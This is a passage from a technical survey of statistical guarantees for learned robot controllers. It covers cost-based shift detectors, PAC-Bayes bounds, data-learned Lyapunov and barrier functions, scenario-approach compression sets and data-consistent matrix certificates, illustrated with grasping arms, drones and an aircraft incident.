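$$p\le e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

If the arm with its bound of 0.1 fails on two new objects in a row, the average cost is 1, so $\tau=0.9$ and the p-value is at most $e^{-3.24}\approx0.04$. This raises an alarm at a cut-off of 0.05, provided that the operator planned in advance to check after exactly two attempts. The false-alarm level is 6%, made up of 5% for an unlucky pair of objects and 1% for a bound that was wrong from the start. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative for pass-or-fail costs. It gives 4% here, but an arm that fails 10% of the time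 fails twice in a row with probability 1%. In ten attempts, the detector needs five failures to raise an alarm, while an exact binomial test needs four.

The second version of the detector puts a lower limit on how much worse the new environments are. With probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$,

$$C_{\mathcal D'}(\pi)-C_{\mathcal D}(\pi)\ge\Delta C=C_{S'}-\overline C-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

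where $\mathcal D'$ is the new distribution. The detector raises an alarm when $\Delta C$ is positive. For the two failed grasps, $\delta=0.01$ and $\delta'=0.04$ give $\Delta C=0.003$, which is just enough. A little algebra shows that the two versions raise exactly the same alarms if the cut-off for the p-value is $\delta'$. The advantage of the second is that $\Delta C$ also indicates the size of the change.

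In the extended 2025 paper, Farid and colleagues added a test in the opposite direction. It uses a lower bound on the training distribution's cost, $\underline C$, which is the training cost minus the same kind of margin. If the new average is far enough below $\underline C$, the detector labels the environments "not shifted", meaning no worse than the training environments. If the average is far enough above $\overline C$, it labels them "shifted", and otherwise "unknown".

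The name "not shifted" is misleading, because the detector will seldom give this verdict for an unchanged environment. With ten episodes and a cut-off of 0.05, the average cost has to be 0.39 below $\underline C$, so the environment must be much easier than in training. For the arm, this verdict is practically impossible, because the square-root margin would make $\underline C$ negative and no cost is below zero. In one drone simulation, the rooms were easy enough to lower the average cost by 0.6, and the detector declared over 95% of test sets "not shifted". Allowing more errors can reduce the number of "unknown" verdicts, but Farid and colleagues illustrated this with total error rates from 25% to 55%.

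The false-alarm level limits how often unchanged environments cause an alarm, not the chance that a given alarm is false. A remark in the extended paper confuses the two. Suppose the environment has become worse in 1% of batches, the detector catches 80% of these, and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 batches, 80 give correct alarms and 495 give false ones, so 86% of the alarms are false. To judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, an operator needs an estimate of how common such changes are, which the method doesn't provide.

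The share $\delta'$ of the false-alarm level applies afresh to every batch, while the share $\delta$ concerns the training data and the drawn controller, which stay the same. If these yield a bound that is too low, every later batch has a raised chance of a false alarm.

### Grasping and flying

In the grasping experiments, an arm used a depth image of an object to choose a position and angle for its gripper. It had to lift the object by 10 cm without touching it with the palm. Farid and colleagues first made the task harder in stages by widening the area in which the mugs could stand from 10 cm × 10 cm to 60 cm × 60 cm. Both detection scores rose steadily as the failure rate grew. They then replaced the mugs with bowls, and the detector raised an alarm after four trials in simulation and after three on a real arm. These numbers are close to the minimum for the method, because with a bound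 of 0.1 the detector can raise an alarm after three trials only if all three fail, and after four trials if three fail.

The drone was a harder case because its costs lie between 0 and 1 and a moderate change raises the average only a little. To raise an alarm, ten flights have to average 0.39 above the bound. The real flights through narrower gaps, which scored 0.81, averaged about 0.29 above it. That would be a large deterioration for any operator, but ten flights were too few to confirm it. Moving from simulation to the real drone also caused no alarm, as long as the fan was off.

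Farid and colleagues compared their cost-based detector with two that examine the network's output. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) treats a low probability for the network's preferred manoeuvre as a sign of unfamiliar input. MaxLogit does the same with the raw score from which the network computes that probability. In the extended paper, both flagged nearly all the harmless rooms with four obstacles. In the conference version, *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), where the cost began at 300 mm from an obstacle instead of 500 mm, MSP flagged 95.7% of the test sets and MaxLogit 50.9%. The cost-based detector again flagged 0.1%.

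The two output-based detectors, however, caught more of the small deteriorations, which the cost-based detector mostly missed. They can also react to a single image before the drone takes off, while the cost-based detector has to wait for bad flights. But their thresholds had no guarantee. Farid and colleagues set them for 5% false alarms on the training rooms, and both detectors exceeded that rate on new rooms from the same distribution.

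### Costs without an upper limit

All of this relies on costs between 0 and 1. Control engineers more often add up squared deviations and squared commands, as in the linear-quadratic problem, and such a sum has no upper limit. Boroujeni and colleagues compress it with

$$\tilde L=C\tanh(L/\gamma),$$

which is nearly proportional to $L$ for small costs and never reaches $C$. For $\gamma$ they suggest the cost of the system without a controller or disturbances. The certificate then limits the average of $\tilde L$, not of $L$. A run that costs $3\gamma$ already scores 99.5% of the maximum, so a disastrous run counts for hardly more. The alternative is a cap above every possible cost, but Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the worst controller under consideration would then determine the bound.

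Boroujeni and colleagues restrict the prior and posterior to controllers that keep the closed loop stable, provided that the system is stable to begin with and the model is exact. Each controller subtracts the predicted state from the measured state to recover the latest disturbance, then passes the sequence of disturbances through a network that is stable for every setting of its weights. The theory covers only disturbances with finite total energy, which excludes persistent noise. Their 2024 conference paper, *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees*, gives only an upper bound on the cost. The 2025 version adds a lower bound, which a detector needs to return a "not shifted" verdict.

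In June 2026, Herceg gave certificates for the quadratic cost itself, for linear systems with a known model and Gaussian disturbances. An upper bound on the true cost can fail only if the recorded average is too low, and costs that can't be negative limit how far too low it can be. For Gaussian disturbances Herceg calculated this exactly and obtained a margin of about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\hat C\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)+\ln(n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}} .$$

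The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi\sim P}\ln\frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)}$, is the average of the logarithmic term in the first bound. The factor $\hat C$ measures how strongly the closed loop amplifies disturbances, so minimising the bound favours controllers that amplify them less.

Herceg also avoids the random draw. In suitable coordinates, the cost is a convex quadratic function of the controller's parameters. The controller at the centre of the posterior therefore has a cost no higher than the posterior average, so a certificate for the average also holds for that controller. Applying the bound directly to the central controller would not work, because a single point has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. Estimating the disturbances' covariance from data adds a further correction to the margin.

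The table shows average costs on new disturbances for the mass on a line. Ridge regression, a standard remedy for overfitting, adds a penalty for large parameters.

| Recorded sequences | Lowest training cost | Ridge | PAC-Bayes | PAC-Bayes certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164 | 4.96 | 3.22 | 97.5 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 4.47 | 3.23 | 44.5 |
| 40 | 4.08 | 3.69 | 3.24 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 3.40 | 3.32 | 3.23 | 11.2 |
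| 400 | 3.19 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 5.68 |

With ten sequences, the method finds an excellent controller, but the certificate is very loose. Most of the gap between 3.22 and the certificate of 97.5 comes from uncertainty about the covariance. With the true covariance, the certificate for the same controller would be 10.5. Even the bound in the last row is a weak basis for a monitor, since the true average cost could rise by 79% before reaching it.

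Such a monitor would also need a new alarm rule, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to unbounded costs. Non-negative costs limit how far an average can fall below its mean, but not how far it can rise above it. Without further assumptions, the rule would have to rely on Markov's inequality, which gives the average at most a 5% chance of exceeding twenty times the bound. Assuming that disturbances are also Gaussian in operation would allow a sharper rule, but an alarm could then also mean that the disturbances were no longer Gaussian.

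Two other papers from 2026 drop the requirement of a known model. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) covers linear systems, and in November Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, extended the approach to nonlinear ones. They have in mind a factory whose products differ slightly in mass or friction. The engineer runs each of a finite set of candidate controllers $n$ times on products from the line. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average true cost over the posterior is at most the average recorded cost plus

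$$\frac{\lambda B}{2n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)+\ln(|\Lambda|/\delta)}{\lambda},$$

where the engineer may choose $\lambda$ after seeing the data from a list $\Lambda$ written down beforehand. The posterior weight of each controller is its prior weight times $e^{-\lambda\hat C}$, rescaled to add up to 1, where $\hat C$ now stands for that controller's average recorded cost. In simulations of a wheeled robot, this came close to the best possible performance without knowledge of the robot's parameters.

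The bound is for the posterior average, but it holds for every posterior at once, so it also covers a single controller. If the engineer puts all the posterior weight on one controller $\pi$, the divergence becomes $\ln(1/P_0(\pi))$, the same term as in the bound for a finite list of drones. For one of 100 controllers with equal prior weight, this is about 4.6.

The difficulty is $B$, an upper limit on the mean squared cost of a run. The engineer doesn't need to know the dynamics, but does need to know how much the state can grow in one step, and calculates $B$ by assuming the worst growth at every step. If the state's size can square at each step, a limit of 2 becomes 4 after one step, 16 after two and $2^{1024}$ after ten. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that $B$ may be very conservative for systems that could be unstable, and report moderate values for certain stable ones.

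## Lyapunov and barrier functions learned from trajectories

A bound that assumes the worst growth at every step of a run soon becomes too loose to be useful. A certificate function avoids this by computing one number from the state and limiting how that number may change in a single step.

### Conditions on a single step

A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. For a closed loop $\dot x=f(x)$ with its target at zero, this means

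$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\;\text{ and }\;\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0\quad\text{for }x\neq0 .$$

In discrete time, the last condition becomes $V(x_{k+1})<V(x_k)$.

For example, let $x$ be the drone's sideways distance from its planned path in metres, and suppose the controller removes 20% of it at each step, so $x_{k+1}=0.8x_k$. With $V(x)=x^2$ we get $V(x_{k+1})=0.64\,V(x_k)$, so after ten steps $V$ is about 1% of its initial value. With a neural network in the loop there is usually no formula for the state after ten steps, but the same argument works if we can establish the one-step condition.

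A barrier function shows that a system stays safe. It is at most zero at every possible start state, positive at every unsafe state, and never rises along a trajectory. (Some authors reverse the signs.) Suppose a drone starts within 1 m of its path and there is a wall 5 m from the path. If $x$ is the drone's distance from the path in metres, $V(x)=x^2-1$ meets the first two conditions, because it is at most 0 at the start and 24 at the wall. If $V$ also never rises during flight, the drone can't hit the wall. The third condition is stricter than necessary. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes variants in which $V$ may rise by a limited amount at single steps, as long as it has no net rise over any $k$ steps.

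### Random disturbances

Gusts can push the drone outwards even if its controller is good, so with random disturbances $V$ can't fall at every step. The usual condition is that it doesn't rise on average:

$$\mathbb E[V(x_{k+1})\mid x_k]\le V(x_k),\qquad V\ge0 .$$

Probability theorists call such a process a supermartingale. Suppose each step multiplies the drone's distance from the path by either 0.6 or 1.2, with equal probability. A bad step raises $V=x^2$ by 44%, but on average $V$ is multiplied by $(0.36+1.44)/2=0.9$. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that $V$ ever reaches a level $b$:

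$$\Pr\Big(\sup_k V(x_k)\ge b\Big)\le\frac{V(x_0)}{b}.$$

This holds because the average of $V$ is still at most $V(x_0)$ when each run is stopped as soon as $V$ reaches $b$. Every stopped run has $V$ of at least $b$, so at most a fraction $V(x_0)/b$ of the runs can be stopped. A drone that starts 1 m from the path therefore hits the wall at 5 m with probability at most $1/25$, or 4%. With $V=|x|^3$, the average factor is 0.972, which is still below 1, and the bound drops to $1/125$, or 0.8%.

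If the gusts don't fade near the path, even this condition is too strict. For $x_{k+1}=0.8x_k+w_k$, where $w_k$ has mean zero and variance 0.01, the average of $x^2$ rises when the drone is very close to the path. We can allow $V$ to rise by up to $c$ per step on average, but then the bound grows with the number of steps $T$:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{k\le T}V(x_k)\ge b\Big)\le\frac{V(x_0)+cT}{b}.$$

With $c=0.01$, the drone has at most an 8% chance of hitting the wall in 100 steps, but the bound reaches 100% after 2,400 steps. If the gusts are Gaussian, no method can do better in the long run, because a large enough gust will eventually come. For disturbances with a bounded range, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that a system can stay in a safe region forever with positive probability only if the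 region contains a smaller set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. For gusts of at most 0.2, the strip within 1 m of the path is such a set, since $0.8\times1+0.2=1$. Their method uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching such a set safely, but it requires a known model of the system.

### Learning the function from runs

Finding $V$ by hand is difficult, and the standard algorithms need the equations of the system. The alternative is to make $V_\theta$ a neural network with weights $\theta$ and penalise every violated condition. For a barrier function and a recorded trajectory $\xi=(x_0,\dots,x_T)$, a typical loss is

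$$L(\theta,\xi)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in G_I}\max(0,V_\theta(x))+\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in G_U}\max(0,-V_\theta(x))+\max\Big(0,\;\max_k\big[V_\theta(x_{k+1})-V_\theta(x_k)\big]-s\Big).$$

$G_I$ and $G_U$ are grids of start states and unsafe states, and $s$ is the largest rise allowed in one step. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the loss is zero on all recorded trajectories. Computing the loss doesn't require the system's equations, because the recording already contains each next state. But a flexible network can satisfy the conditions on every recorded trajectory and violate them on a new one.

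Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, bounded the probability of this. They draw $n$ start states at random, record the trajectories, and look for a function that satisfies the Lyapunov condition on all of them with a margin $\gamma$ to spare. The error of the result is the probability that a new trajectory violates the condition, without the margin, at any time. For a function with $K$ parameters, it is at most of the order of

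$$\frac{K\log^3 n}{\gamma^2 n},$$

so ten times as much data reduces it by somewhat less than a factor of ten. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so for a neural network it doesn't produce an actual percentage.

Boffi and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot that receives a random push and returns to standing under a hand-tuned controller. They trained the function $V$ on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 others, counting a trajectory as a violation if $V$ failed to decrease as required at any of 199 steps. The median upper bound on the violation rate over 30 trials was 1.11%, at 99% confidence. When they instead held back a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories for testing, it was 1.99%. A robot can violate the condition at one step and still end up standing, so these percentages don't measure how often it falls over.

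### The few trajectories that determine the result

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026), in *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, obtain an actual percentage without a separate test set. They cover three properties of a run of $T$ steps: the system reaches a goal, it avoids an unsafe region, or it does both. Let $v_I$ be the highest value of $V$ on the start states and $v_U$ its lowest value on the unsafe states. For safety, $V$ must be at most zero on the start states and positive on the unsafe ones, and at every step

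$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)<\frac{v_U-v_I}{T}.$$

If $v_I=0$, $v_U=1$ and $T=100$, $V$ may rise by just under 0.01 per step, so after 100 steps it is still below 1 and the run is safe. To certify that the system reaches a goal, $V$ must be above $-\ell$ everywhere in the permitted region outside the goal and positive outside the permitted region. It must also fall by more than $(v_I+\ell)/T$ per step until it reaches $-\ell$. The combined property uses both sets of conditions. Once the system has reached the goal, $V$ may rise again by less than $(v_U+\ell)/T$ per step, which is too slow for the system to become unsafe in the remaining time.

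The bound comes from the scenario approach, which studies what happens when an engineer replaces a condition on all possible cases with the same condition on $N$ sampled cases. Usually only a few of the samples determine the result. For example, if a threshold is the highest of 1,000 costs, one flight determines it and the other 999 could be deleted without changing it. Rickard and colleagues call a subset of the trajectories a compression set if training on it alone gives the same function as training on all of them.

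A small compression set implies that new trajectories rarely violate the learned function's conditions. Suppose we train on $N+1$ independent trajectories and two of them, the compression set, determine the function. Each trajectory is equally likely to have been recorded last, so the last one is in the compression set with probability $2/(N+1)$. Otherwise, the first $N$ trajectories would have given the same function, and the last one satisfies its conditions. Averaged over training sets of $N$ trajectories, the probability that a new trajectory violates the conditions is therefore at most $2/(N+1)$, or about 0.2% for $N=1000$.

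To keep the compression set small, Rickard and colleagues use an unusual training procedure:

1. Start from fixed weights and train until the conditions on the start and unsafe states hold.
2. Add the trajectory with the highest loss to the compression set, and adjust the weights to reduce its loss.
3. Continue with the worst trajectory in the set, even if others now have a higher loss, as long as the adjustment also helps those others.
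4. If a trajectory with a higher loss needs an adjustment in a conflicting direction, add it to the set and follow it.
5. Stop when the loss no longer improves. If it is still above zero, discard the whole compression set and start again with the remaining trajectories.

All discarded trajectories count towards the final size $C$ of the compression set. With confidence $1-\delta$, a new trajectory violates the property with probability at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ solves

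$$\frac{\delta}{2N}\sum_{m=C}^{N-1}\frac{\binom mC}{\binom NC}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-N}+\frac{\delta}{6N}\sum_{m=N+1}^{4N}\frac{\binom mC}{\binom NC}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-N}=1 .$$

When $C$ is much smaller than $N$, the second sum is negligible and the equation simplifies to

$$\binom NC\,\varepsilon^{C+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-C}\approx\frac{\delta}{2N},$$

of which we take the larger solution. Rickard and colleagues use $N=1000$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, so the right-hand side is $5\times10^{-9}$. For $C=2$, the left-hand side is $499{,}500\,\varepsilon^3(1-\varepsilon)^{998}$, which equals $5\times10^{-9}$ at $\varepsilon=0.0204$. This matches the 2.039% that they report for one four-dimensional system. It is ten times the average of 0.2%, mainly because the confidence is so high. A compression set of 1 would give 1.8%, and one of 10 would give 3.6%.

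They compare this with checking directly whether each of the 1,000 trajectories has the property, without learning a function. The table shows averages over five repetitions:

| Test | Bound with a learned function | Bound from direct checking | Time to learn the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system, reaching a goal | 2.6% | 1.8% | 4.6 hours |
| Same system, safety | 5.2% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
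| Same system, both | 3.7% | 1.8% | 5.6 hours |
| Eight-dimensional system, safety | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.3 seconds |
| Two-dimensional system with a larger unsafe region, safety | 38.8% | 4.2% | 5.0 hours |

The eight-dimensional system was the easiest, probably because its start and unsafe states are simple to separate. The size of the compression set depends more on the problem's difficulty than on its number of dimensions. In the last row, some trajectories do become unsafe, but only 1.1% of new ones. A bound of 38.8% corresponds, by the formula, to a compression set of about 300 trajectories. Each round of discarding removes the whole set, so most of the 300 were probably harmless.

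Direct checking gave a smaller bound on the failure probability than the learned function did in every test, and it took only seconds. Its 1.8% bound is still higher than necessary, since the binomial formula gives 1.1% for 1,000 runs without a failure at the same confidence. The reason to learn $V$ anyway is that it has a value at every step, which a controller or monitor could use before the run ends, whereas counting failures requires finished runs. Rickard and colleagues hope to use $V$ to design controllers.

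The bound also assumes that $V$ has the right sign at every start state and every unsafe state, but training checks the sign only on a grid. These checks require no new runs, although in eight dimensions a grid with ten points per axis has 100 million points.

### A margin for model error

A team that has learned a model $\hat f$ of the system can also use the model to choose commands, provided it allows for the model's errors. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, record calibration trajectories and give each one a score, the largest difference between $\hat f$ and the true dynamics at any time in the run. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold $q$ that a new run exceeds with at most a chosen probability. The controller then has to satisfy a stricter Lyapunov condition:

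$$\nabla V(x)\cdot\hat f(x,u)+\lambda V(x)+\|\nabla V(x)\|\,q\le0 .$$

An error of size $q$ can raise the rate of change of $V$ by at most $\|\nabla V\|q$. So if the error stays below $q$ throughout the run, the true $V$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. For a barrier function $h$ that is positive in the safe region, the corresponding condition is $\nabla h\cdot\hat f+\gamma h-\|\nabla h\|q\ge0$.

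In one of the four simulated examples, a car with a target speed of 20 m/s follows another driving at 15 m/s. The gap $z$ in metres must be at least the distance the following car covers in one second at its speed $v$, so $h=z-v$. The calibration runs gave $q=0.102$ for a failure probability of 5% over five seconds. The gradient of $h$ has length $\sqrt2$, so the extra term is 0.144. With $\gamma=2$, this is equivalent to requiring a gap 7 cm longer. The controller with the margin stayed safe from all 30 start states, while the same controller without it violated the gap requirement. Results were similar in the other examples, which were an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart and a car steering around an obstacle.

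The weak point is the assumption that the scores are exchangeable. The controller depends on $q$, so the calibration runs usually come from a different controller, which may visit other states where the model has other errors. Hsu and Tsukamoto allow the controllers to differ but still assume exchangeability. They mention that weighted conformal prediction could relax this assumption, but with a lower guaranteed probability.

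The stricter condition can also be impossible to satisfy close to the target. If $V$ is quadratic, the extra term shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target, but the natural decrease of $V$ shrinks with the square of the distance. Hsu and Tsukamoto bound the size of such violations with a second conformal threshold, $\rho$. $V$ is then only guaranteed to fall towards $\rho/\lambda$, and the two failure probabilities add.

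### A failed search as an alarm

If finding a Lyapunov function shows that a system is stable, it is tempting to treat a failure to find one as an alarm. Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, tried this on the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight that met severe turbulence near Greenland in 2024. The candidate is a quadratic function of the altitude error $e$ and its rate of change,

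$$V=\begin{pmatrix}e&\dot e\end{pmatrix}Q\begin{pmatrix}e\\ \dot e\end{pmatrix},$$

and a neural network searches for a matrix $Q$ that makes $V$ positive and falling. The search succeeded for normal flight and for the period up to the onset of the incident. In the incident itself, the network's weights diverged.

Shen acknowledges that failing to find a Lyapunov function doesn't prove instability. Samari and colleagues likewise note that failing to find a barrier function doesn't show whether the system is safe. Some theorems guarantee that systems with the desired property have a certificate function, but a search covers only some functions and may miss one that works. For example, the system $x_{k+1}=0.5x_k+2y_k$, $y_{k+1}=0.5y_k$ is stable. A search limited to multiples of $x^2+y^2$ would fail, because this function rises from 1 to 4.25 in one step from $(0,1)$. A wider search could find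 $x^2+16y^2$, which falls at every step.

The successful searches are weak evidence too. Since noise makes $V$ rise at some points, Shen accepts a function if $\dot V\le c$ at every sample and calculates $c$ afterwards from the same data. Any quadratic function passes this test on a finite record if $c$ is large enough, so the training that diverged had failed to find a function that did exist. A positive $c$ also allows $V$ to grow forever. The value of $c$ was higher for normal flight (4.89) than for the period up to the incident (2.35), although it also depends on the scale of $V$.

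The flight is a poor example of instability. Shen dates it to March 2024 and attributes the loss of altitude to a control system anomaly. Flightradar24's *Severe turbulence leads to SAS A330 inflight engine shutdown* (2024) gives the date as 14 November and reports that the pilots descended deliberately after one engine stopped, to an altitude suitable for flying on the other. They then restarted the engine and climbed back to 36,000 feet. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A330-343 LN-RKS, Thursday 14 November 2024* (2024) reports the same descent and climb. The two accounts differ only on whether the engine shut down automatically or the crew shut it down after a low oil pressure warning. A monitor that measures only the distance from cruising altitude can't distinguish a planned descent from a loss of control.

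A failed search could still be useful as an alarm if we knew how often searches fail in normal operation. Measuring this would require running the search on many ordinary stretches of flight, including planned descents, and using the final training loss as the score. A threshold set from the ranks of these scores would have a known false-alarm level, as long as new stretches are exchangeable with the old ones. Shen's two successful searches are far too few to set such a threshold.

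### From new trajectories to a whole region

The bounds of Boffi and Rickard apply to a new trajectory whose start state comes from the same distribution as the data. Even if the violation probability is only 1%, there can be a small set of start states from which a violation always occurs. To claim that a whole region is safe, we have to rule out such sets, and trajectories alone can't do that.

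Boffi and colleagues add three assumptions for this. The start states are uniformly distributed over the region, trajectories that start close together stay close together, and the function and the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast they vary. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the start states violates the condition, no ball of bad states can be larger than that share of the volume. In a region shaped like a ball of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions, every start state that isn't too close to the edge then has a good one within a distance of about

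$$r=\varepsilon^{1/p}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.1 in two dimensions. In twelve dimensions, the usual number for a drone's position, orientation and velocities, it is 0.68, so a nearby good trajectory gives hardly any information. Boffi and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with dimension unless the system has further structure.

The one-dimensional drone illustrates the argument. Its function $V=x^2$ changes by $-0.36x^2$ per step. Suppose we don't know this formula, but do know that within 1 m of the path the change varies by at most 0.72 per metre (a Lipschitz constant). We test 101 points from −1 to 1 m, spaced 2 cm apart. Any point in this range is within 1 cm of a tested one, so the changes at the two points differ by at most 0.0072. If $V$ falls by more than that at a tested point, it also falls at all points within 1 cm. This proves that $V$ falls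 at every distance between 0.15 and 1 m. Closer to the path, the decrease is too small for the test to confirm, and the theorem of Boffi and colleagues likewise excludes a small ball around the target. In twelve dimensions, the same spacing would require about $10^{24}$ points.

Rickard and colleagues compared their method with a 2023 method by Nejati and colleagues, which uses Lipschitz constants to conclude that a system is always safe. For a two-dimensional model of an electric motor, the older method needed 257,149 samples to reach 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and reached a weaker conclusion with the same confidence, that at most 1% of runs are unsafe. On a four-dimensional system, the older method could guarantee a confidence of only $10^{-30}$. The Lipschitz constants for that system were also estimates, and if an estimate is too low, the conclusion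 that the system is always safe does not follow.

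## Certificates that cover every system consistent with the data

Trajectories can rule out a small set of bad start states only when combined with an assumption about the system's equations. Suppose engineers know that the system is linear and that no disturbance exceeds a certain size. A short record then excludes most of the possible systems. If all the remaining ones have the required property, the real system has it too, from every start state and with no failure probability.

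### Three steps of one flight

Let $x$ again be the drone's sideways distance from its path in metres, with $x^+=ax+w$. The number $a$ is unknown, and a gust $w$ shifts the drone by at most 0.1 m per step. In one flight, the successive distances were 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 m. Each step limits $a$ to the range from $(x^+-0.1)/x$ to $(x^++0.1)/x$:

| Step | Possible values of $a$ |
|---|---|
| 2 m to 1.5 m | 0.70 to 0.80 |
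| 1.5 m to 1.2 m | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 1.2 m to 1.0 m | 0.75 to 0.92 |

Only values from 0.75 to 0.80 fit all three steps. They are all below 1, so the closed loop is stable. The drone's next distance from the path is at most $0.8|x|+0.1$, so from any start it approaches the strip extending 0.5 m on either side of the path, and once inside it never leaves.

This flight would be a single data point for the statistical bounds. Here each step counts separately, because the limit on gusts applies to every step regardless of what came before. Steps that start farther from the path are more useful, since the range from one step has width $0.2/|x|$. A step that starts 0.1 m from the path excludes hardly anything. The limit on gusts matters just as much. If gusts could reach 0.5 m, the same flight would allow every $a$ from 0.5 to 1, including $a=1$, for which the drone never returns to its path.

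### From intervals to matrices

With several state variables and a command $u$, the system becomes $x^+=Ax+Bu+w$, where $A$ and $B$ are unknown matrices and $w$ is the disturbance. The recorded states, commands and next states form the columns of the matrices $X_-$, $U_-$ and $X_+$. A pair $(A,B)$ is consistent with the data if the disturbances it implies, $W=X_+-AX_--BU_-$, obey the assumed bound. This bound usually limits their total size through $WW^\top\preceq R$, meaning $v^\top(R-WW^\top)v\ge0$ for every vector $v$.

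For the drone, the squares of three gusts of at most 0.1 m add up to at most 0.03. This gives

$$-7.69a^2+12a-4.66\ge0,$$

or $a$ between 0.73 and 0.83. The range is wider than before because a limit on the total allows one larger gust. To prove stability for the whole range, we can write

$$1-a^2=\left(-7.69a^2+12a-4.66\right)+\left(6.69a^2-12a+5.66\right).$$

The first bracket is at least zero for every consistent $a$, and the second is positive for every $a$, consistent or not. So $a^2<1$ for every consistent system.

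Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020) proved a matrix version of this argument, the matrix S-lemma, in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*. Under mild conditions, one quadratic matrix inequality implies another exactly when such a split exists, with some multiplier $\alpha\ge0$ in front of the first bracket ($\alpha=1$ in the example). Finding the split means solving a linear matrix inequality, which standard software does efficiently, so a single calculation covers infinitely many systems.

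The certificate is a matrix $P$ that defines a Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^\top Px$, and the same $P$ must make $V$ decrease under every system consistent with the data. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) takes a similar approach with barrier functions. It encloses the consistent systems in a set built around one central model, treats the deviation from that model as an extra disturbance, and searches for one barrier function that holds for all of them.

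### Certifying performance

Stability says nothing about how strongly the system reacts to disturbances. Kristović, Jokić and Lazar (2025), in *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis ... from Noisy Input-State Data*, therefore require more of $P$, and call a matrix that meets the stricter conditions a performance certificate. Let $z$ be an output that should stay small, such as the movement of a car's body on a rough road. One such condition is

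$$V(x^+)-V(x)\le\gamma^2\|w\|^2-\|z\|^2 .$$

If the system starts at rest, $V$ starts at zero and can't become negative. Summing over all steps then gives $\sum\|z\|^2\le\gamma^2\sum\|w\|^2$, so $\gamma$ limits how much the closed loop amplifies disturbances. Engineers call this $H_\infty$ performance. It is a case of dissipativity, which means that a stored quantity, here $V$, never rises by more than the amount supplied from outside. The other common measure, $H_2$ performance, is a limit $\mu$ on the root-mean-square output when the disturbances are random, uncorrelated and of unit variance.

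Kristović and colleagues compute a linear controller and its certificate together. They tested this on a simulated unstable system with three state variables, using 20 recorded steps and a controller that measures only two of the variables. The table compares the certified limits with the values for the true system:

| Size of disturbances in the recording | Certified $\gamma$ | True $\gamma$ | Certified $\mu$ | True $\mu$ |
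|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 0.05 | 5.66 | 4.73 | 4.08 | 3.86 |
| 0.1 | 7.46 | 5.44 | 4.76 | 4.10 |
| 0.2 | 10.39 | 7.74 | 6.19 | 4.81 |

Disturbances in the recorded data enlarge the set of consistent systems, which loosens the certificate. They also worsen the true performance, because the controller has to suit every system in the set. Kristović and colleagues prove that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for one $P$ to work for the whole set. Tightening the certificate while still using one $P$ therefore requires better data.

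This method needs a recording of the full state. A follow-up from May 2026, *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis ... from Noisy Input-Output Data*, replaces the state with a window of past inputs and outputs. But engineers then have to record the disturbance $w$ during the experiment, for example by driving the car over a road whose profile they have measured.

### A neural controller on an unknown pendulum

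*Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu, 2026) analyzes an existing neural controller with known weights, connected to an unknown linear plant (the system without its controller). The network makes the closed loop nonlinear, so the paper bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, $\tanh(v)$ lies between $0.76v$ and $v$, so the proof treats the neuron as an unknown gain from 0.76 to 1. A wider range of inputs needs a flatter lower line, which makes the inequality harder to satisfy.

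The certificate is therefore local. It consists of a matrix $P$ and the ellipse $x^\top Px\le1$, which must be small enough to keep the neurons within the assumed range. The closed loop returns to its target from every start state in the ellipse, so the ellipse is an inner estimate of the region of attraction, the set of all start states from which the loop returns to its target.

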